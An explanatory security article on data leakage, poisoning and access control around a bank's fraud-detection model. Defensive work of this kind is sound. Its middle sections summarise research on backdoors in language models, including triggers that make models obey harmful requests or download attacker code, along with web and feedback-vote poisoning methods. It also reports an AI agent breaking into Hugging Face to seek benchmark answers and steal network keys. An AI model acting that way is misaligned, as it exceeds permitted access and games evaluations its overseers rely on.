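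Demontis and colleagues' attacks worked with little data, which also seems to conflict with these results, but the attacks had different aims. Demontis and colleagues pushed each digit as far as the limit allowed towards the only other class, which leaves some room for error when the real model differs from the substitute. The digit attack in the table had to make the model give one particular wrong answer out of nine.

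Knowing the training records hardly helped in poisoning the picture classifier. For the malware detector, the number of records mattered more than whose they were. The attack worked 27% of the time with 8,514 of the owner's records, 24% with the same number of similar records from elsewhere, and 39% with 43,865 similar records. Someone who steals a whole dataset gets a larger number of records, all of them the owner's.

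Hiding features protected the malware detector much better. An attacker who knew 60% of them succeeded 13% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 5% of the time. Suciu and colleagues conclude that hiding features is the most promising form of secrecy for this kind of model. But a stolen dataset usually reveals the features along with the records, because they are the columns of the table. The bank would keep some of this protection only if it calculated important features during training, such as the number of payments a card had made in the past hour, and stored the code for calculating them away from the dataset.

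### Finding cases the model has barely seen

A thief can also look for the model's weak points by counting how many transactions of each kind the dataset contains. If the bank's million transactions include only 30 payments for ferry tickets, all genuine, the training data contains almost no evidence about ferry fraud. Even if nearly 10% of all ferry payments were fraudulent, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no fraud in 30 of them. The model may handle such payments well by treating them like train tickets, but a criminal would have reason to try them first.

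An outsider with a sample of similar data can also count how often each type of payment appears, but the counts may be misleading. If a type of payment occurs 20 times in the full dataset, there is a 12% chance that a random tenth of the records contains none of them. The outsider would then wrongly conclude that the model had not been trained on that type. Suciu and colleagues describe this as a general problem for attackers with incomplete records, who can overestimate how well their attack will work.

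The labels are probably more useful than the counts. A criminal who has already used stolen cards at the bank can look up those payments in the dataset. Any still labeled "genuine" have gone undetected, and the model has been learning from them as examples of normal spending. Recent labels are less reliable because customers may not have reported the fraud yet.

A fraud detector can also protect some customers badly. *FRAUDability* (2023) considers an attacker who trains a substitute detector to find these customers. A customer with very few past payments might be one of them, because the bank has little basis for deciding what is unusual. The attacker collects data from a similar shop or platform, so a leak at one bank could help someone choose victims at another.

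### Choosing records to imitate or contradict

Besides helping a thief attack a finished model, the dataset can help an attacker who can get records into the bank's retraining data poison the next one.

Suciu and colleagues designed their poisoning attack for an attacker who can add records but can't choose their labels. The attacker starts with existing records that resemble the target and already have the label the attacker wants the target to receive. The attacker then alters copies of these records to resemble the target slightly more. Each copy should still look ordinary enough to get the same label as the original, but together the copies change how the model classifies the target. Without the dataset, the attacker has to guess which existing records to start from.

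Guessing wrongly which records the owner has can weaken an attack. In the picture-classifier experiments, attackers who had more outside records to choose from sometimes did worse than those with fewer. The researchers' explanation is that poison works better when the records it imitates are in the owner's data, and these attackers more often imitated records that weren't.

Coverage matters here too, because added payments change a score more when the dataset contains few similar ones. As a simplified example, suppose the bank's model scores a payment by the share of fraud among the most similar past payments. If 10 of 12 similar payments are fraud, the score is 83%. After someone adds 15 similar payments labelled "genuine", the score falls to 10 out of 27, or 37%. If there had been 1,200 similar payments, 1,000 of them fraud, the same 15 additions would lower the score only from 83.3% to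 82.3%. Someone who has read the dataset knows which of these situations applies, and which fraud labels a corrupt investigator would have to contradict.

The attacker may not need to know much about the model. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) considers a data supplier who plants a backdoor without knowing how the customer will train the model. The attack still worked when the supplier prepared it with a different type of network and a different training method than the customer used. Keeping the type of model secret is therefore weak protection against someone who knows the data.

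### When the test data leaks too

The bank's testers compare a candidate model with the current one on a set of records. Those records are often kept in the same storage as the training data, so one theft can take both. The thief can then run the same check before the bank does.

Suciu and colleagues use the performance drop ratio, which is the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's, to measure what such a check would detect. Their attacker estimates this ratio on a substitute model and abandons the attack if the drop would be too obvious. For the malware detector, the fully informed attacker correctly predicted a ratio of 0.99. An attacker with a tenth of the training records predicted 0.90 when the actual ratio was again 0.99, and so might have abandoned an attack that would have gone unnoticed. Better data makes this mistake less likely.

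The experiment measured only the effect of leaked training records, but leaked test records should improve the forecast further, because the attacker can run the same comparison that the bank will run. The attacker can also see which kinds of payment are missing from the test set. If a certain kind makes up one in 10,000 transactions, a random test set of 20,000 will contain about two, and there is a 14% chance that it contains none. An attacker who has read the test set can choose a missing kind, rather than hope that their target is missing, and corrupt the model's judgement of those payments. The candidate's measured accuracy will not reflect the damage.

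A supplier who has leaked test records can also cheat by training a model on them, so that its score measures memory instead of skill. A buyer who unknowingly tested the original image classifier from the LiRA experiments on its training pictures would have overestimated its accuracy by six points. AI systems may also seek out test answers. The one that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was reportedly looking for benchmark answers in datasets there, though the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

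The bank can replace a leaked test set with payments that arrived after the theft. But the true fraud labels for those payments arrive late, so the bank may have to rely on the leaked set for months.

### Whether to rely on secrecy

*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises owners to minimise what an adversary knows, because information about a model's performance, architecture and training data can help someone develop attacks. In one of its examples, the owner has fine-tuned a public model. An attacker who knows which one can build a substitute from it, and the similarity makes attacks developed on the substitute more likely to work on the owner's model. The imaginary bank would face this risk with the language model that drafts its case notes.

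The advice is more moderate than its heading. It is mainly for owners to weigh the risk of what they choose to publish against the benefits of sharing, which include better security for everyone who builds such systems. It also includes the caveat that details of many working models may already be public.

One argument against relying on secrecy is that attackers can often get similar data elsewhere. If the bank also has a model that reads handwritten amounts on cheques, anyone can train a substitute on public collections of digits, and the results of Demontis and colleagues suggest that a small collection would be enough. Keeping the bank's own cheque images secret still protects its customers' privacy, but does little to protect the model from evasion.

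Fraud detection differs from cheque reading because labelled examples of fraud are scarce. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) argues that this makes substitute models extremely hard to use against card-fraud systems. The paper notes that an attacker who imitates normal spending needs only genuine transactions, which are much easier to find because they make up most of any random sample. So while the bank's dataset remains secret, an attacker would struggle to use a substitute model but could still use the cruder method of imitating normal spending. A leak would therefore remove much more protection from the fraud model than from the cheque reader.

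*FRAUDability* describes an attacker who overcomes this scarcity by using data from a similar business. The two papers disagree about how easily someone could obtain such data, and neither settles the question for a particular bank. If several banks see the same kinds of fraud, each bank's secrecy depends partly on the others keeping their data secret, and one breach at a shared supplier could expose all their datasets.

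Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. The bank can replace a stolen key, but it can't replace the records of a million past payments, so it can only wait for the stolen copy to go out of date. If the bank trains on the most recent 12 months of payments, a thief who copied the data once has three-quarters of the current training records after three months and none after a year. A thief who also has a supplier's key that still works could keep the copy up to date.

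For these reasons, the bank also needs protections that still work against someone who has read everything. One is to limit how many features an attacker can control. When Suciu and colleagues let a fully informed attacker control only about 40% of the malware detector's features, the attack's success rate fell from 50% to 32%. Their poisoning attack on a model that predicts data breaches at companies worked 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% of the time in another where the attacker could influence fewer features. However, restricting which pixels the attacker could change did not make poisoning the picture classifier less successful. At the bank, a fraudster can freely choose the details of a payment but has little control over the merchant rating that an outside company supplies, as long as that company's own data is sound.

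Training a model to resist altered inputs is another option. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, some with such defences. On CIFAR-10, the most successful attack made undefended models wrong 98% of the time, on average. The most successful attack on defended models reached 29%, and only when the attacker's substitute model was also defended. The defended models had an average error of 12% on unaltered images, compared with 6% for undefended models.

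The same researchers calculated how much an owner would gain by hiding whether a model had a defence. For any single attack, secrecy reduced the attacker's expected success by at most about one percentage point. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and reduced success by 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet. In these tests, the defence itself protected the model far more than hiding it did. The tests didn't cover the secrecy of training data, which could be worth much more to a bank whose fraud labels are hard to find elsewhere.

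## How poisoned data enters through retraining

To poison the fraud model, an attacker who has studied the bank's dataset still has to get records into the next training run. They can do this by changing the stored training dataset, if they have permission, or by influencing the data the bank collects for its next update. Influencing the collected data often requires no login, and each retraining run gives the attacker another chance.

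### Changing stored records and influencing new ones

Write access gives an attacker more control. A data engineer can alter old records as well as add new ones, and can delete the few examples of a particular fraud so that the model never learns to recognize it. An investigator may be able to change only the labels, but the labels are what the model learns to predict. An outsider with a stolen key can also tamper with the data if the key allows writing, as the Microsoft storage link did. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) treats retraining as a separate phase of a system's life and warns that people who supply datasets, starting models or training software may have a chance to tamper with them.

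A fraudster can influence the training data through the bank's ordinary data collection. If nobody checks a transaction, the bank treats it as genuine unless a customer complains, and a fraudster who pays with their own card won't complain. Any payment the current model lets through is therefore likely to become an example of normal spending for the next model. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) says more generally that owners usually guard a training dataset well, but retraining lets attackers feed in data through the running system.

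Other training data arrives in similar ways. Customers tap "yes, that was me" in the bank's app, contractors return labels, and an outside company sends merchant ratings. If the bank fine-tunes its note-drafting language model on investigators' ratings of the drafts, those ratings influence the model too. Most of these people can't change old records, and many can't choose a label. But any poisoned data they submit can look like normal business, so the bank may find no suspicious login afterwards.

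### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses a set P of poisoned records, at most k of them. The maintainer then trains on P together with the clean dataset D, without knowing which records are which. Training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss L:

θ(P) = argmin_θ Σ L(θ, z), summed over every record z in D and P

The attacker wants the poisoned data P that maximises G(θ(P)), where G measures the attacker's goal on the finished model, such as the number of stolen cards it accepts. The attacker controls P but not the training, so the effect of each choice of P depends on the maintainer's training run. A stolen copy of the training data D is useful because the attacker can rehearse that run with different choices of P.

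Both levels can be seen in a model with one parameter. Suppose the bank stores the average genuine payment to ferry companies and flags anything more than €100 above it. Training means taking the average, which is the number with the lowest total squared error. With 100 past payments averaging €40, the limit is €140. A fraudster who wants payments of €150 to pass must raise the average to €50, using payments of at most €140 so that the bank accepts them as genuine. Twelve payments of €140 before the next retraining run would bring the average to €50.71. With 10,000 past payments, the fraudster would need 1,112 such payments.

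For an average, then, the number of poisoned records needed grows in proportion to the clean data. Some larger models behave very differently.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies the same problem for models trained on people's choices between answers. It analyses how many samples an attacker needs, both when they write the whole dataset and when they add to an existing one. Poisoning a monthly update is usually the second case.

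### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source* distinguishes three types of poisoning by the attacker's goal: availability, targeted and backdoor. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything. A saboteur at the bank might flip labels at random until the model missed far more fraud or raised too many false alarms for investigators to handle. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of fraud detected from 88% to 47%. Anyone who tests the model on correctly labelled records is likely to notice such damage.

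A targeted error changes the model's output for chosen cases and has little effect on the rest. For example, a fraudster who owns a shop might want the model to accept stolen cards there. If few of the bank's customers use the shop, overall accuracy will barely change.

A backdoor lets the attacker choose which case to exploit after the model has been retrained. For example, an employee might relabel a group of frauds as genuine, all for the same unusual amount, say €61.37. If the model learned to treat that amount as a sign of a genuine transaction, any stolen card could then work for that amount at any shop. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) planted backdoors in models of bank transaction sequences. But its methods involved changing the model's parameters or architecture, which requires more access than adding a few bad records.

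Mondaq uses "poisoning" only for deliberate manipulation, so the bank's script that misread foreign currencies would not count. A model trained on the script's output could still be just as wrong as one trained on poisoned data.

### How far clean data dilutes the poison

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 of the month's 20,000 new records. The poisoned records' share of the training data depends on how the bank retrains. The last column shows the result if the attacker adds another 100 poisoned records every month for a year.

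| Data used for training | Records in the first month | Poisoned share in the first month | Poisoned share after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New batch only | 20,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Last 12 months | 240,000 | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| Whole dataset | 1,020,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Fine-tuning on the new batch alone makes the poisoned share of the training data about fifty times larger than retraining on everything does. An attacker who keeps adding poisoned records every month can make up some or all of that difference. A bank that retrains on the whole dataset also uses each poisoned record in every run until someone removes it, whereas fine-tuning on each new batch uses it in only one month's run.

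The amount of data used for retraining matters most when an attack aims to make the model less accurate overall. Flipping 5% of the labels would mean 1,000 false labels in a monthly batch but 51,000 in the whole dataset. A corrupt team that checks 3,000 transactions a month could add 1,000 false labels within a month but would need 17 months to add 51,000.

Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can poison a fraud model. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions, because production systems process so many. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) tested poisoning against several fraud detectors using two real bank datasets. Their attack worked even when the attacker knew little about the target. Their countermeasure reduced the stolen amount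 by up to 100%. The argument about volume is more convincing for a global card network than for a bank with 20,000 transactions a month. It also assumes that the attacker needs a substantial share of the data, which experiments on language models have cast doubt on.

### Why 250 documents were enough

For a simple backdoor in a language model, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

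The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each token is. A rise of 50 means the text has noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, with no visible protective effect.

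A plausible explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to respond to it differently. In the ferry example, by contrast, every honest payment moves the average back towards its old value.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The formula they fitted to the results gives the success rate for β poisoned records in a dataset of n as

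0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned records when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. The researchers caution that many other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers matter less than the small difference between them.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made a larger difference. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 records, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned records needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A maintainer can lower the rate, but this also slows the model's learning from good records.

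If fraud models behave the same way, retraining on the whole dataset would protect the bank from backdoors much less than the fiftyfold dilution suggests. But they may not, because a transaction is only a short row of numbers and some honest customers will spend exactly €61.37, so clean data could contradict the backdoor.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers placed the poisoned documents directly in its training data. An attacker on the web would first have to get the documents collected and past the filters, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* therefore overstates the evidence when it reports that attackers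 need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a model of any size.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Later clean training often weakens a backdoor, but the speed varies. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors had all worked almost perfectly at first, but their success rates fell slowly and at different speeds. In the Llama experiments, the success rate dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 clean records. The imaginary bank would need five months to collect that many, and the figure may not apply to its model.

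Examples that contradict the planted behaviour work much faster. In the German-switching version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But a maintainer can write such examples only after guessing what the attacker planted.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes an attack whose triggers are chosen so that training steps that improve the model on clean tasks also tend to preserve the backdoor. The backdoor remained effective even when users fine-tuned the model on unrelated tasks. Techniques that stop a model from forgetting useful skills, such as replaying old data, also made the backdoor more persistent. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), earlier experiments showed that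 a backdoor that makes a model write vulnerable code could survive safety training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor could survive all the training that turns a new language model into an agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to teach the models to run commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the models download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained a certain company's name. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the attacker's command.

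| Model size | Success with a company name in a file path | Success with a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file-path trigger is particularly worrying because it can appear in a user's own request, without further action by the attacker. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

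This behaviour needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish did. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, a two-hundredth of the original amount, the success rate with the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single run of the largest model. That is still ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, so 250 is not a general threshold below which training data is safe or above which an attack will work.

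### Poison from the public web

The bank's transactions don't come from the web, but the language model that drafts its case notes probably learned from web pages before the bank fine-tuned it. In 2023, it was still unclear whether an outsider could reliably get poisoned data into such a model's training dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do it.

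One attack exploits image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Each user has to download the pictures, sometimes years after the dataset's creators looked at them. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and supply different pictures. Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. When they simulated the attack on their own copy by replacing 1,000 of about 400 million pictures, the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

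The other attack exploited Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers use for training. An attacker could predict when the snapshot process would reach an article and edit it just beforehand. Even if moderators reversed the edit minutes later, the snapshot would still contain it.

The researchers warned the owners of the ten image datasets they had studied, and six then adopted checks that reveal whether a picture has changed. Three datasets published later lacked these checks. A bank has the same weakness if it approves a supplier's merchant ratings one month and trains on a new download the next without checking whether it has changed.

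More recent work has measured how much planted text survives the filters that developers apply to web data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

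0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting. Advertisements did not work because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

Getting poisoned text into the training data did not guarantee a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them clean instruction training. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the planted bias, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable after clean training, so size alone doesn't determine whether poison persists. One difference between the studies is that Hu and colleagues planted a fixed response to a trigger, whereas Graf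 and colleagues planted a general preference that the clean training may have contradicted.

### Poison from user feedback and hired labellers

Companies that offer chatbots also retrain them on users' votes. An attacker can exploit this even though users can't write the answers that enter the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one when it appears. Training on these votes can make the model favour the false statement when someone later asks an ordinary question.

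The researchers tested this mainly on a 7-billion-parameter model. With 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, the model chose an invented fact about a non-existent animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

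The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers were poisoned. The exception was insecure programming, where the planted flaw appeared in 60% of the model's solutions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to teach it a new claim that contradicts what it has learned.

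The effect also depended on the training method. Most of these results come from a method that uses separate up and down votes. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also used DPO, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Its models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the training pairs, but that preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

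Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and did not test a commercial chatbot, whose owner may have safeguards against this kind of poisoning. Their results still show that votes can do harm even though users don't write the answers.

Hired labellers can do similar damage by reversing their judgements. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which a labeller flips selected preferences so that the model writes noticeably longer answers, with little effect on its other behaviour. At the bank, a contractor who handled a tenth of the checked transactions would label 300 a month. A supervisor who rechecked a sample would probably notice if 100 of those labels were false, but 20 would be easier to miss.

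### Real cases and demonstrations

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) noted earlier reports of real poisoning attacks on bots, antivirus engines and spam filters. Such systems often learn from material that the public sends them, much as the fraud model learns from payments.

The evidence for large language models is weaker. ExecutiveGov describes research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat propaganda. Later research found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites. These citations could mean that the propaganda entered the chatbots' training data, but a chatbot that searches the web can also cite pages it never trained on.

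TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the web with misleading material, and artists who alter their pictures so that models learn less from them. It does not identify a commercial model that either group has damaged. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had bought expired domains to poison the data, and found none. Souly, Hu, Hillel and their colleagues all poisoned models that they had trained or fine-tuned themselves, so their results show what is possible but not how often it happens.

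No public report describes an attacker who stole a model's training data and then used it to poison the same model. The published accounts of the Fireworks breaches describe theft of customers' datasets but no changes to them. According to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, Fireworks believes the attackers wanted money and may have planned to sell access to language models.

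The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so an owner who relied on such tests would not have noticed the poisoning or reported it.

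## Restricting access while maintainers do their work

Most of the attacks described so far depend on access that somebody needed for maintenance. The bank can't withdraw that access without letting its fraud model go out of date, but it can limit each person and program to the records, permissions and hours that a job requires. The table shows one possible policy for the imaginary bank. The "data owner" is the manager responsible for the training dataset.

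| Job | Minimum data | Permission | Duration | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Incoming payments, scores and a statistical summary of the training dataset | Read, by software | Continuous, renewed yearly | Data owner |
| Collecting the monthly batch | 20,000 new records | Add records, but not change old ones | A few hours a month | Data owner |
| Labelling | Assigned cases and those customers' histories | Read, and label assigned cases | Until the case closes | Head of the fraud team |
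| Repairing the currency fault | Amount, currency and time from 700 payments | Read, and propose corrections | Two days | Data owner, plus a second engineer for the corrections |
| Retraining | 240,000 records from the last 12 months, without names | Read, by software | Seven hours a month | Model owner |
| Testing | Held-out records and results from two model versions | Read | Until the bank accepts or rejects the candidate | Risk manager |
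| Release | A file of parameters | Replace the live model | One hour | Someone who did not train the model |
| Fine-tuning by a supplier | A cleaned copy of 3,000 case notes | Read | One week | Data owner and security team |

Testing needs particular care because anyone who sees exact scores from two versions can compare them. The testing software could score every record with both versions but show testers only totals for each kind of payment unless they request an individual case.

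A policy like this works badly for faults that nobody understands yet. The currency fault might first appear as a small drop in accuracy, and the engineer can't ask for 700 foreign payments before suspecting that currencies are the problem. If every guess needs a new request, the engineer will ask for the whole table. The bank can make that less tempting by approving an investigation in stages. The engineer would start with summaries, move on to 50 sample rows, and get the 700 payments once there is a reason to examine them.

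### Separating reading, changing and releasing

Someone who can read the training data can leak it. Someone who can change the data can poison it, and if they can also release models, they could put a poisoned model into service alone. If the bank gives these permissions to different people, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and an outsider who steals one login gets only part of the access the attack requires.

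At the bank, the biggest change would be for the data engineers, who can currently read and write everything. Under the new policy, the collection program could add rows to the current batch but couldn't change older batches. An engineer who wanted to correct an old record would submit the correction for a colleague to check and apply.

Software needs separate roles too. In its outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) applies least privilege, the rule of granting only the access a task requires, to services and AI agents as well as people. It suggests giving training pipelines, live models and monitoring agents their own identities and limiting each to specific datasets. If the bank's programs all used one account, the bank couldn't tell from its logs which program had read a record.

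Separating roles slows repairs. A correction that took an hour may now wait a day for a reviewer, and a team of three may be unable to fill every role when one member is on holiday. Teams in that position tend to share passwords, which lets one person act in roles the bank meant to keep separate.

Reviewers also save time by checking samples, which offers little protection against a careful insider. If an engineer hid 10 false changes among the 700 corrections, a random sample of 20 would include any of them only about 25% of the time. A better check is for the reviewer to read the repair script, run it independently and compare its output with the engineer's, which covers all 700 rows.

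Separating roles does not prevent poisoned data from entering through ordinary business. A fraudster can add payments to a bank's training data by using a card, without holding any role at the bank.

### Temporary credentials instead of standing keys

A temporary credential is a key that the bank creates for a single job, in place of a stored key. When the monthly run starts, the training program proves its identity to a service that issues credentials. The service checks that a run is due and issues a token that gives read-only access to the dataset and expires after seven hours. The storage system checks the token at every request and rejects it after it expires.

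Long-lived keys are much more useful to an intruder than short-lived tokens, which may have expired by the time someone finds them in an old notebook or backup. According to tl;dr sec, the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stole a reusable network key and used it to add 181 machines to the company's private network over four days. Tailscale, which makes the network software, recommends short-lived tokens instead.

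Temporary credentials offer less protection against a thief who is already inside a running job. The thieves that Wiz followed in the autumn of 2026 tested stolen keys within 30 minutes, well before a credential with a seven-hour limit would expire. Restricting the credentials to one dataset still helps, because it limits what the thief can copy.

The main drawback of expiring tokens for maintainers is failed jobs. If a run takes eight hours instead of the expected six, the token expires and the run stops near the end. After this happens once or twice, people request the longest duration allowed or paste a permanent key into the code. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's account of security tests by IBM, describes finding credentials in notebooks and in the environment variables of machines that run training code. If the issuing service can renew a token while the job is running, maintainers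 have much less reason to use these workarounds.

How tightly the bank can restrict access also depends on its storage company. Some services can't restrict a key at all, while Cloudflare can limit one to certain network addresses, according to Wiz's *S3 Clones in the Neoclouds*. On Vultr, the command that lists a customer's storage projects also returns their keys, so anyone allowed to view the list can also use the storage.

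All six services that Wiz examined support presigned links, which give access to a stored file for a limited time. A bank that can't restrict its keys could keep them to itself and send a supplier a one-hour link to a single file. However, anyone who obtains the link can use it until it expires, and Wiz warns that browser extensions and other software may record it.

### Logs and emergency access

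An access log should record who opened which dataset, for what job, and how many rows they read. It should not contain the rows themselves, or the log would become another copy of the data. The bank also needs to keep the log where the people whose access it records can't edit it.

The policy table makes the log more useful because it gives the amount of data each job is expected to use. Uber's alerts did not go off when an attacker used a supplier's valid credentials. An alert that compares the amount of data read with the amount expected for the job might do better. An engineer approved to read 700 payments has no reason to read a million, so the alert could flag that activity whether the engineer or a thief is using the account.

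Some storage services can't produce such a log, and Amazon's leaves it off by default because of its volume and cost. Logging hardly slows the maintainers, but someone has to read the alerts. Maintainers can also bypass the log unintentionally by downloading a dataset once and working on the local copy, since the log doesn't record how that copy is used.

Approval rules also need an exception for emergencies. Suppose the model starts blocking every payment at two on a Sunday morning, when the usual approvers are asleep. An engineer could log in under their own name, state the reason and receive wider access for two hours. The system would immediately alert a manager and record the engineer's actions. On Monday, someone who wasn't involved would check that the access matched the stated reason and that no copies of the data remained.

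The bank should separate emergency permission to replace the model from emergency permission to read the data. In this example, the engineer can restore the previous version without opening any customer records, then look for the cause on Monday with ordinary approval. But if ordinary approval takes days, staff will start calling routine work an emergency. A rising number of emergencies may mean that the normal process is too slow. The Monday reviewers could miss this if they consider only one case at a time.

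### NIST's maintenance controls

Many of these measures have long been part of general computer security. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes a family on maintenance. FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)*, from the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, lists that family's 28 controls and enhancements. Much of the wording concerns equipment, such as spare parts and removable media, but most of the requirements make sense for a model too.

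The control on controlled maintenance requires an organisation to schedule, approve, monitor and document the work, then check that any security controls the work might have affected still function. After the currency repair, that check should include closing the engineer's access and deleting the debugging copy.

The catalogue requires organisations to approve and record remote maintenance, use strong authentication, and close the session and network connection when the work is finished. They must keep a list of the suppliers and other outside people and companies authorised to do maintenance, and a qualified employee must supervise anyone who lacks the necessary authorisation. The catalogue also requires organisations to approve, monitor and periodically review maintenance tools, which at the bank could include notebooks, experiment-tracking services and AI agents.

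Some of the most useful enhancements are optional under FedRAMP, which sets baselines of required controls for different classes of service. None of the baselines includes reviewing the logs of remote sessions for unusual behaviour, approving each session individually or verifying that the connection has closed. An intruder with a supplier's valid login could meet the basic authentication requirement, so log review might be the bank's best chance of noticing the intrusion.

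The catalogue requires an organisation to remove specified information from equipment before sending it away for repair. A dataset that the bank uploads to a supplier isn't equipment, so the bank could follow this control literally and still send every customer's name. Other parts of SP 800-53 cover exchanges of information, but the bank would do well to apply the same rule to data.

### Where the AI overlays stand

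NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt the general catalogue to particular kinds of AI system, but they are behind schedule. NIST had aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January 2026 outline, it moved the draft on predictive AI, the category that includes fraud models, to between April and June, and scheduled final versions of the whole series for 2027.

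On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project to follow an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only an August 2025 concept paper and the January outline, so the bank has a useful preview but no finished overlay to follow. A separate NIST draft on AI data centres was open for comment until 25 September. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the final version may become part of procurement and contract requirements.

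The January outline divides a model's life into training, deployment and maintenance. Its proposed controls include minimising personal information in training and testing, but none come from the maintenance family. NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes that organisations already follow the catalogue's moderate baseline. CSF Tools' *MA-4* shows that this baseline covers remote maintenance, so the omission doesn't mean AI systems are exempt.

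Unlike ETSI's table, the outline treats confidentiality as a concern after release, since it applies a control against data exfiltration to the maintenance stage.

### Removing secrets and identifiers

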